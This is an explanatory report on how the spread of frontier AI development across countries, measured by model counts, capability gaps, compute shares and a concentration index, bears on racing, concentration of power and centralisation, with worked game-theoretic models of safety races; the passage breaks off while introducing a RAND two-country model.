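# How the spread of AI development across countries affects racing, concentration of power and centralisation

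## What dispersion means, and how widely AI development is spread today

Dozens of companies, universities and state institutes train their own AI models. Far fewer train the most capable ones, and nearly all of those are in the United States or China. Governments increasingly treat where AI is developed as a matter of national power. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask how this affects whether developers in rival countries will cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other, whether one country or company could become far more powerful than the rest, and whether the developers will eventually merge into a single project. Development can be "spread" across countries in several different senses, and the answers depend a good deal on which one is meant.

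Suppose that four companies build the world's best AI models, that they are about equally good at it, and that all their offices, data centres and staff are in the United States. They compete for the same customers and engineers, but they are under the same laws, so Congress could require all four to test their models before release, and courts could enforce this. Now suppose instead that the same companies are spread out, with one in the United States, one in China, one in France and one in India. They are still competitors and as evenly matched as before, but no legislature can bind more than one of them. Each government has a national stake in its own company's success, and whatever power the technology brings goes to four states instead of one. An agreement to slow down would need something like a treaty, and some way for each side to check on the others.

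The two worlds differ in their *international dispersion*, which is how widely control of the projects at or near the frontier, and of the inputs those projects need, is spread across countries. A *project* is any organisation, private or public, that trains its own advanced AI models. OpenAI is a project and a government laboratory could be one, but a bank that pays to use OpenAI's model is not. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the projects that build them. As the best systems improve, a project can drop off the frontier if its own systems do not.

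*Racing* means developing AI faster, and putting less into safety, because a competitor might reach a goal first. The goal is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, or *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Some writers set a higher bar for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and argues that striving to reach it first risks a race to the bottom on safety. Two firms can compete hard on price without skimping on safety tests, so competition alone is not racing in this sense. A *lead* is how far one project or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. A lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals is called a *decisive strategic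 advantage*.

*Concentration of power* means that a few actors hold a growing share of economic, military or political power, either among countries or within one. *Centralisation* is the narrower term for merging several AI projects into one, whether within a country, within an alliance or worldwide.

Development can be dispersed without being competitive, and competitive without power being widely shared. The four American companies have no international dispersion, but they might race harder than four national projects whose governments have made a deal. If four countries host one project each, development is dispersed, but no project has a domestic rival. A joint project controlled by twenty states would be completely centralised, but power over it could still be more widely shared than power over AI is now. If one state controlled the same project, it would be just as centralised, and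 power over it would be concentrated in that state. Leads are also separate from dispersion, since moving the companies in the example didn't change the gaps between them.

### Counting projects and models

There are at least three ways to measure dispersion. The first is to count the projects in each country, or the models they release, which helps show how many parties an agreement would need. The second is to measure the capability gap between different countries' best models, which helps show who could plausibly win a race. The third is to identify who controls the inputs: computing power (*compute*), the chips that supply it, talent and money. This helps predict who will still be near the frontier in a few years.

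*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the earliest survey of active projects that aim to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 such projects in 37 countries. That count makes frontier development look more widely spread than it was, because it includes any project trying to build AGI, whatever its chances. A small academic group counts the same as Google's DeepMind, and very few of the 72 were anywhere near the frontier. The total also depends on how thoroughly one searches. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published both surveys, credits improved methods with finding more projects in 2020 than in 2017, so the difference between the two totals cannot simply be read as growth.

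A count of notable models is more informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, uses a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, by its historical significance or by its citations. As of 12 February 2026, the list for 2025 had 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. The split was similar in 2024. *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives 73 cutting-edge models for the United States and China together that year, against 13 for the rest of the world.

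Even this list overstates how widely frontier development is spread, because a notable model need not be a frontier model. It is also only a rough guide to nationality. A model counts towards a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Organisations are easier to count, and just three of them, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, made 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, as part of Google, which makes sense for tracking who owns a project but less for tracking whose laws apply to it.

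Weighting each model by the compute that went into training it removes most of the dispersion that remains. The writer Dror Poleg does this with Epoch AI's list, splitting multinational models equally between their countries. In his chart, with data to 7 August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. ("Estimated" matters here, since several leading American developers no longer disclose the details of their training runs.)

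The number of data centres in a country is a very misleading measure of its AI development. Stanford HAI reproduces figures showing that in 2025 the United States had 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. This does not mean Germany is ahead of China in AI, because a room with a few racks counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips. Stanford HAI warns that the ranking ignores size, computing capacity and use.

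### The gap in capability

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a round-up dated 25 October 2026, collects several estimates of how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The estimates measure the gap in different ways.

The gap looks smallest on Arena, a site where people see two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 2.7% figure often quoted for this gap means little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena points work like chess ratings, so a difference of 39 means that voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had trailed by only 5 points, so the gap on this measure widened somewhat over the following year. Arena probably understates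 the gap, since ordinary prompts often don't need a frontier model and two good answers to them will look alike.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, instead estimated the American lead in time, at around 6.5 months. Heffernan reports that, in IFP's analysis, American projects have roughly 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, which would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. IFP attributes the difference between the two figures to adversarial distillation, in which Chinese developers query American models in bulk and train their own models on the answers. China's embassy called such accusations against the Chinese company Moonshot AI entirely unfounded.

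If IFP is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their models, even without improving them. Distillation also helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake the leader, since they can only copy what the leader has already built. When progress speeds up, the same 6.5-month lag means a larger gap in capability.

The lag also varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026, ranked highly on public leaderboards. But a joint assessment by the American and British governments found it significantly below the latest American frontier models in cyber capabilities, an area where a lead has direct military value.

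Kimi K3 is an *open-weight model*, meaning Moonshot published its trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. This complicates the idea of a national gap, because countries can use published weights from abroad even though AI projects mostly stay in one country. A government with a data centre and no AI project can run Kimi K3 on its own machines under its own laws. Heffernan lists Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the Chinese developers with highly ranked models in late 2026, and notes that Chinese developers favour open weights. If the best open-weight models are Chinese, they cannot be closer to the frontier than the best Chinese model, so IFP's 6.5 months is also a rough minimum for the open-weight lag. A country that relies on these models therefore gets capabilities at least half a year old. The weights do not give it the ability to train the next model, and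 it depends on a foreign developer continuing to publish.

Projects in other countries are further behind. The best known is probably Mistral AI in Paris, and France, where it is based, produced one notable model in 2025. South Korea produced five, most of them from LG AI Research. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) states that no *middle power*, a country other than the United States or China with real economic or technical weight, can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own. ECFR reached much the same view and thought catching up would probably cost too much for any one middle power, which is why proposals for joint projects keep appearing.

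### Who controls the inputs

Compute is the input with the best data, though the data need careful interpretation. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". They divide each chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The world's total grew roughly 3.3-fold a year from 2022, reaching about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

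The most recent figures for each country's share of AI compute come from customs records and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported on 27 October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* breaks the American figure down by year. The United States received between 60% and 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. On this measure, dispersion has been falling fairly fast.

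China's share is less certain. A chart from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), puts it at 15%, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at 5%. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
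| Compute that ended up in China, with Chinese-made chips | about 10% | 2022 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| "Frontier AI compute" | 15% | 2025–26 | MUFG |
| AI chips by number, whatever their power | 18% | 2022 to June 2026 | Banyan Hill |

Smuggling alone could change the ownership figure substantially. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. That implies China had around 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the world's stock at the time. The range is too wide for the difference between 10% and 12% to be reliable.

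A deeper problem is that a chip's location does not show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own country figures, since customers can use many of the machines remotely through cloud services. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, installed machines in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A count by location would assign these machines to Southeast Asia, even though Chinese companies were using them. Such rental is generally legal under American export rules. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

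Figures on who owns AI compute also don't show who uses it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But most frontier developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In May 2026, frontier developers were using less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A country's share of AI compute is therefore closer to a measure of the compute its projects could draw on than of the compute they have.

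Countries outside the United States, China and Europe have small but growing amounts of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes they will hold around 11% of the total by the end of the decade, more than Europe. It cites announcements of almost 24 gigawatts of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but acknowledges that projects this large may be more likely to go unfinished. These figures don't show whose projects will use the data centres.

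Chip production is more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia designs the chips behind over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Shares of installed compute do not reflect this dependence on TSMC. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which Epoch AI expected in September 2026 to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year.

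Investment and spending follow a similar pattern, though the ratio between the United States and China depends on what is counted. According to Heffernan, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This exaggerates the difference because it leaves out China's state guidance funds. Goldman Sachs projected that large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related capital goods in 2026, and large Chinese ones $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. The European Union's plan for public-private "AI Gigafactories" amounts to €20 billion over its whole life, according to ECFR.

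Talent is much more dispersed than any of this. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. Its dataset leaves out China, which would rank high if included. TIME cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which China produces far more top researchers than the United States does, and the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Yet the frontier has not spread beyond two countries, which suggests that, for now, compute and money limit its spread more than a shortage of skilled people does.

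### One number for concentration

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index). The same sum works for countries. If $s_i$ is country $i$'s share of the world's AI compute, then

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

If one country has everything, $H = 1$. If $n$ countries have equal shares, $H = 1/n$. The four companies in the opening example have equal compute, so $H$ is 1 when they are all in one country and 0.25 when each is in a different country. The inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same concentration.

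Epoch AI's shares for 2022 to mid-2026 are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The two big shares contribute

$$0.72^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.518 + 0.010 = 0.528 .$$

If the remaining 18% were spread across very many countries, it would add almost nothing to $H$. If it were all in one country, it would add $0.18^2 = 0.032$. So $H$ is between 0.53 and 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 or 1.9 countries with equal shares. MUFG's older shares (75% and 15%) give an index of about 0.59. For new compute in the first half of 2026, the American share of 78% alone contributes 0.61. The same calculation for the notable models of 2025, across the seven places listed above, gives 0.43, equivalent to 2.3 countries with equal shares.

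Almost all of the 0.53 comes from the American share, so "1.8 equal countries" should not be read as two rival powers. If China doubled its share to 20% at the expense of small countries, the index would rise from about 0.53 to 0.56, indicating more concentration even though the leader's main rival had grown stronger. The index cannot distinguish growth in the main rival's share from growth in the leader's, a difference that matters for studying racing.

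The index also doesn't account for how many projects there are inside each country. The five American companies with 71% of the world's compute add at least 0.50 to the index when counted as one national block, but would add only 0.10 as five separate firms of equal size. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the American government could and would direct the five as one. The index also leaves out remote access, the quality of algorithms, how the chips are used, and Taiwan's hold on chip production, which is greater than its own stock of compute would suggest.

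The index's most important omission is capability. China has about a seventh of the American total of compute and is around half a year behind, through some mixture of copying, rented and smuggled chips, and its own research. Compute alone would suggest that no country was close to the United States. So projects attempting to develop advanced AI are widely dispersed, but the ability to build systems at or near the frontier is concentrated in two countries.

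## How the number of competing projects affects safety

If we set aside which countries the four companies in the opening example are in, their number could still affect safety in two ways. Each extra project is another organisation that might cause a catastrophe, even if the others don't rush (the exposure effect). It may also push the others to hurry (the incentive effect). A policy can change one effect without changing the other.

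### Exposure

Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the projects fail independently. The chance that at least one of $n$ projects causes a catastrophe is then

$$1 - 0.95^n ,$$

which gives 5% for one project, about 18.5% for four and about 40% for ten.

The assumption that projects fail independently is a strong one. AI projects hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar systems in similar ways. A developer that trains its model on a rival model's answers may also copy that model's flaws. If every project has the same flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance that at least one fails stays at 5% even with ten projects. The truth is probably in between. If about half of each project's 5% comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent, the chance is about 12% with four projects and about 25%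 with ten.

The formula also depends on what counts as a project. Most of the 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey had no realistic prospect of building anything that could cause a catastrophe, so closing them would have done little to reduce the risk. A single project can also take the same risk repeatedly. If four companies merge and the merged company trains four very different systems, each with its own 5% risk, the total risk is still 18.5%. The merger helps only if it leads to fewer risky attempts or more careful ones.

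A further assumption is that a single failure at a careless project can cause damage that careful projects can't contain. This seems right if attack is much easier than defence, because a safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one would then give little protection. It seems wrong for today's more ordinary failures, which a developer can often notice and fix.

### The incentive to cut safety

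In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the incentive effect alone. Only the first AI can cause a disaster in their model, so extra teams affect the risk only by changing how careful the winner is, not by adding more chances of disaster.

There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

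A team that gives up all its precautions gains one point of score, so $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions makes up for the whole difference in skill between the worst possible team and the best when $\mu = 1$, but only a quarter of it when $\mu = 4$.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams, which ranges from $e=0$, where teams don't care who wins, to $e=1$, where a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They suggest that teams might get there by repeatedly lowering safety a little in response to each other.

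The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Teams know nobody's capability, including their own, so they all choose the same $s$. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$ more than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The price is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in $n$, so it loses $\varepsilon/n$. The two are equal when

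$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s=1$ if $\mu \ge en$. The risk of disaster is $1-s$. Number and enmity come in only as the product $en$, so five teams with enmity 0.2 are exactly as careful as two teams with enmity 0.5.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability $x$ and nobody else's. The same kind of calculation gives

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{k}, \qquad k = e(n-1)+1,$$

or $s=1$ if $x \ge k$. The most capable team always wins, but a weak team takes fewer precautions than a strong one. Averaging over the possible winners, the risk is

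$$1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} \ \text{ if } \mu<k, \qquad \frac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu\ge k .$$

**Public information.** Everybody knows everybody's capability, and what matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the second best. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level $\Delta$ below the leader's. It would then get $s-\Delta$, compared with $s(1-e)$ from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford

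$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1, before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut. The risk is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \ \text{ if } \mu<e, \qquad 1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} \ \text{ if } \mu\ge e .$$

Setting $e = 0.5$ in these formulas gives the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | $\mu=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, five teams | $\mu=4$, two teams | $\mu=4$, five teams |
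|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When cutting corners is a powerful way to get ahead ($\mu = 1$), three extra teams raise the risk whatever the teams know. When skill matters much more ($\mu = 4$), the effect depends on what the teams know. With public information, extra teams always raise the risk, because the average gap between the best team and the second best, $\mu/(n+1)$, shrinks as teams are added. With no information, extra teams do no harm until $n$ exceeds $\mu/e$, which is eight here, and raise the risk after that.

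Extra teams can help only in the private-information setting. Only weak teams cut safety much there, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With $e = 0.5$, five teams are safer than two once $\mu$ exceeds about 3.8, but by then the risk with two teams is only about 5%, so extra teams can't reduce it much. With $e = 1$, the crossover comes at about $\mu = 7.3$, where the risk is about 2.5%. Where the risk is high, adding teams raises it further.

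### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, two such teams take full precautions, but if each learns only its own capability, the risk rises to 56%.

This happens because a team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so the extra danger if it does win hardly affects its expected payoff, and it cuts safety to improve its chances. This brings its score closer to the scores of stronger teams. Those teams now gain more from each small cut in safety, so they cut it too. In this example, the scores bunch into a third of their original range, so a given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by three times as much as before. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only two-thirds.

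Learning about rivals as well can make the race safer or more dangerous. A team that can see it is far ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety, and at low $\mu$ and low $e$ this makes public information safer than private. At high $\mu$, private information is safer, because a dangerous outcome then requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls as $1/\mu^n$. With public information, the second team only has to be close behind the first, and the chance of that falls only as $1/\mu$.

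The information here is about teams' capability. If teams could also verify each other's precautions, they might agree to keep them, which would be a different game. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability could make such agreements harder to reach because it hinders trust.

Armstrong and colleagues (2013) prefer to reduce the number of teams by encouraging mergers. Their model's percentages should not be treated as forecasts. Disaster becomes nearly certain as $\mu$ approaches zero because the model assumes that safety only slows a team down and reduces the chance of disaster. The model also assumes that new teams bring new talent, whereas real startups often take engineers from existing projects. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information setting was close to reality in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can compare released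 models on public leaderboards, which probably puts them somewhere between the private-information and public-information settings.

### Do rivals make a firm invest more?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a closely related question, which is whether firms racing for one invention each work harder when another firm joins. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm spends a sum on research at the start. Firms that spend more have a higher chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that each firm spends less as rivals are added, but the first success still comes sooner because the extra firms more than make up for the smaller budgets.

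*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption, so that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then keep paying for research until one of them succeeds. With this change, each firm spends more as rivals are added.

A small example shows how much the timing of costs matters. If a firm's yearly chance of success is proportional to the square root of its spending, and interest rates are ignored, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's budget by 36% in Loury's model but raises each firm's rate of spending by 78% in Lee and Wilde's. In Loury's model, a new rival makes money already spent less likely to earn a return. In Lee and Wilde's, a new rival also makes the race likely to end sooner, so each firm can afford to spend more per month because it expects to stop paying sooner.

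AI developers have both running costs and upfront costs. Salaries and short-term chip rental stop when a project stops, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A data centre or a chip contract that can't be cancelled is more like the initial sum in Loury's model. So it is hard to predict whether one more competitor would make each existing project spend more or less. But in both models an extra competitor makes the first success come earlier, which leaves less time for anyone, inside or outside the race, to work out how to make the result safe.

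A third answer is that the number of firms makes no difference. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run several research projects and assumed that price competition eliminates the profit if two firms succeed. One more project then earns a profit only if every other project fails, and it doesn't matter which firm owns the others. Two firms each run half as many projects as a monopolist would, so the total stays the same. Mergers may therefore not reduce exposure, since the merged firm may continue all the projects its parts were running.

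That result depends on the assumption of harsh price competition, and other assumptions give different results. Gilbert (2006) surveyed the theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concluded that no prediction about competition and innovation holds under all market and technological conditions. Several of the models he covers suggest that the gap between competitors matters as well as their number. If experience matters a lot and luck matters little, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and new entrants far behind the leader don't affect what the leader spends. If luck matters more, a firm in second place may spend more than the leader to catch up. A tenth AI project two years behind the leader probably affects the leader's incentives much less than a second project two months behind.

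None of these economists included safety in their models. The models help explain the pace of a race, but a developer could respond to a new rival by spending more without cutting its precautions.

### When unsafe behaviour spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in each of which developers choose between two actions. SAFE costs a fixed amount $c$ and moves a developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at speed $s > 1$, where $s$ now stands for speed rather than safety. Developers share revenue $b$ in every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete $W$ rounds of work wins a large prize $B$.

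A developer that plays UNSAFE never takes precautions. With probability $p_r$, it suffers a setback and loses all it has gained. In each round, there is also a probability $p_{fo}$ that others find out it is skipping precautions, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with SAFE and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Unlike Armstrong's teams, which calculate an equilibrium, these developers tend to imitate others who are earning more, so more profitable strategies spread.

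Suppose first that the prize is close and far bigger than the revenue from any round, which Han and colleagues call the early regime. Take $s = 1.5$ and $p_r = 0.6$, and let 1 be what a safe developer earns per round against another safe developer. Ignoring the small revenues along the way, a developer earns:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
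| Unsafe developer | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The 1.2 comes from taking the whole prize instead of half of it, finishing one and a half times as fast, and having a 40% chance of avoiding a setback ($2 \times 1.5 \times 0.4$). Being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, so unsafe behaviour spreads until everyone earns 0.6 instead of the 1 they would all have earned by staying safe.

More generally, developers are collectively better off safe when

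$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s},$$

but safe behaviour wins out over unsafe behaviour only when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

At $s = 1.5$, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers fear a setback enough to act safely without rules. In the *dilemma zone*, between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all gain from a rule that made everyone act safely. Below 0.33, they take risks and earn more by doing so.

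The number of developers changes only the upper threshold. With $N$ of them it becomes

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N .$$

For five developers at $s=1.5$ this is 0.94. So if the risk of a setback is 85%, developers will tend to be safe in a race of two but not in a race of five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for most of their parameter range, although the two models have very little else in common.

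### Why regulating every race can do harm

Below the lower threshold, the risk of a setback is worth taking for the developers, so a rule that forces them all to be safe makes them worse off. At $p_r = 0.2$ and $s=1.5$, developers earn 1.2 each if all are unsafe and 1 each if all are safe, so the rule would reduce their earnings by a sixth.

Slow races give a different reason for caution. When the prize is very far off, the revenue in each round matters much more than the prize. Conditionally safe developers then do well, because a rival can exploit them only once before they copy it. With $b=4$, $c=1$ and no chance of being found out, conditional safety beats constant unsafety whenever $p_r$ is above 0.25, but developers would earn more if they were all unsafe for any $p_r$ below 0.5. Between those values, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk, which a safety rule would discourage.

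These conclusions depend heavily on whose welfare counts. "Social welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other developers in the race, and the early-regime thresholds stayed the same, but neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. In the example with $p_r=0.2$, a developer gains 0.2 per round by being unsafe. If the expected harm to the public is larger than that, the rule is worth having. The harm probably isn't that large for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad restaurant advice, but it obviously is for a system that might kill large numbers of people. The argument against regulating every race is therefore much stronger for ordinary AI products than for AGI.

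In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races in which developers don't all compete with each other. They placed up to about a thousand developers on different networks, where each competes with its neighbours and imitates them. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, almost nothing changed. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have only a few, unsafe behaviour became rarer in the early dilemma zone but didn't disappear.

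Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled races in which some developers always played SAFE, starting with the best connected. When the prize was close, a small minority could move most of the others towards safety, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential firms. But in slow races, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe was often enough to make the whole population safe, even where some risk-taking would have left everyone better off.

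It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier AI. The benefit of uneven networks mostly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so the benefit seems to depend on well-connected developers earning more simply because they compete in more contests. Frontier AI also has only a handful of projects, most of which compete directly with most of the others, so it looks more like the fully connected population of Han and colleagues than like a network of a thousand firms.

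### How competition could improve safety

Competition might also make projects safer. Several projects can try different approaches to safety, and if one finds a method that works and publishes it, the rest can use it. Competitors have the expertise to find faults in each other's systems and a commercial reason to point them out. Customers can switch to a more reliable product, which they can't do if there is only one.

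More projects raise the chance of a safety discovery as well as the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose each project independently has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of finding a method that would cut any project's risk to 1%. With four projects, there is a 59% chance that at least one finds the method. Even if it is always shared in time for every project to use it, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 10% with four projects, compared with about 4% with one.

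The overall risk is 4.2% with a single project and 9.9% with four projects that fail independently. Four projects are more likely to find a method for preventing failure, but this doesn't make up for the added chances of failure. If the danger comes from a flaw that all the projects share, the risk with four projects is only 2.6%, because extra projects don't add chances of failure and any one of them can find the method. The case for several projects is therefore strongest when their systems are alike, and it fails if the project that finds the method keeps it secret.

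Developers may keep their safety methods secret. Gilbert found that where rivals can freely use an invention, more competition usually weakens the incentive to invest in it, because each firm expects a smaller share of the benefit. This applies to safety methods that competitors can copy from a published paper. A developer might publish anyway, because it wants the whole industry to be safe or because a rival's disaster would hurt its own business. It might also publish research that helps its reputation and withhold methods that improve its product.

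There is little direct evidence on how the number of competing projects affects safety. Han and colleagues turned to models partly because data on the AI race isn't easily available. Gilbert's survey of empirical work in other industries found some evidence that new products thrive in competitive markets, and little evidence that monopoly promotes them. This is encouraging for safety features that customers notice and will pay for, such as safeguards that stop an assistant from deleting their files. The finding is much less relevant to precautions against a rare catastrophe whose victims would mostly not be customers.

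The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 compared it with other developers' models, a form of scrutiny that requires more than one developer. However, governments rather than competitors published the assessment, and its finding concerned the model's capabilities, not how carefully Moonshot had built it.

Han and colleagues model customer demand as the probability $p_{fo}$ that people find out about unsafe work and stop using the product. This probability has a large effect in slow races. With the same values as before ($b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$), if nobody ever finds out, developers that are always safe lose out to unsafe ones unless the risk of a setback is above 64%. If people find out half the time, the safe developers win at any level of risk. When the prize is close and very large, though, the thresholds do not depend on $p_{fo}$, because a few rounds of lost revenue matter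 little to a developer that expects to win the prize. Customers can therefore push AI companies that depend on ordinary sales to work safely, but they would have much less influence over companies that believed they were months away from superintelligence.

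## What changes when the competitors are in different countries

The teams in Armstrong's model and the developers in Han's have no nationality. When the four companies in the opening example are in four different countries, no legislature can bind them all, so a government that imposes strict safety tests on its own company may let a company abroad take the lead. Even if the governments agreed on a common rule, no court would have the power to make them follow it.

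A state that loses a race to superintelligence may also fear that it will no longer be able to defend itself, whereas a company that loses a commercial race loses customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this fear using two competing economies that prioritise relative capability over absolute safety. An economy that pauses to work on safety falls behind if the other does not, so both cut safety towards the lowest level they can manage.

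*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a state could end up gambling with human survival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds one, because 10% is less than 20%. Someone who cared about humanity as a whole might choose differently, since people could survive Chinese domination.

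Competitors in different countries also tend to be more secretive and to trust each other less. In her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI is in datasets, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. A government that can't tell whether a rival's project is defensive will tend to assume it is a threat and expand its own, which alarms the rival in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

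### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two identical countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace at which it does less to reduce risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive $A$. The other receives $B$, its gain from using the AGI its rival developed.

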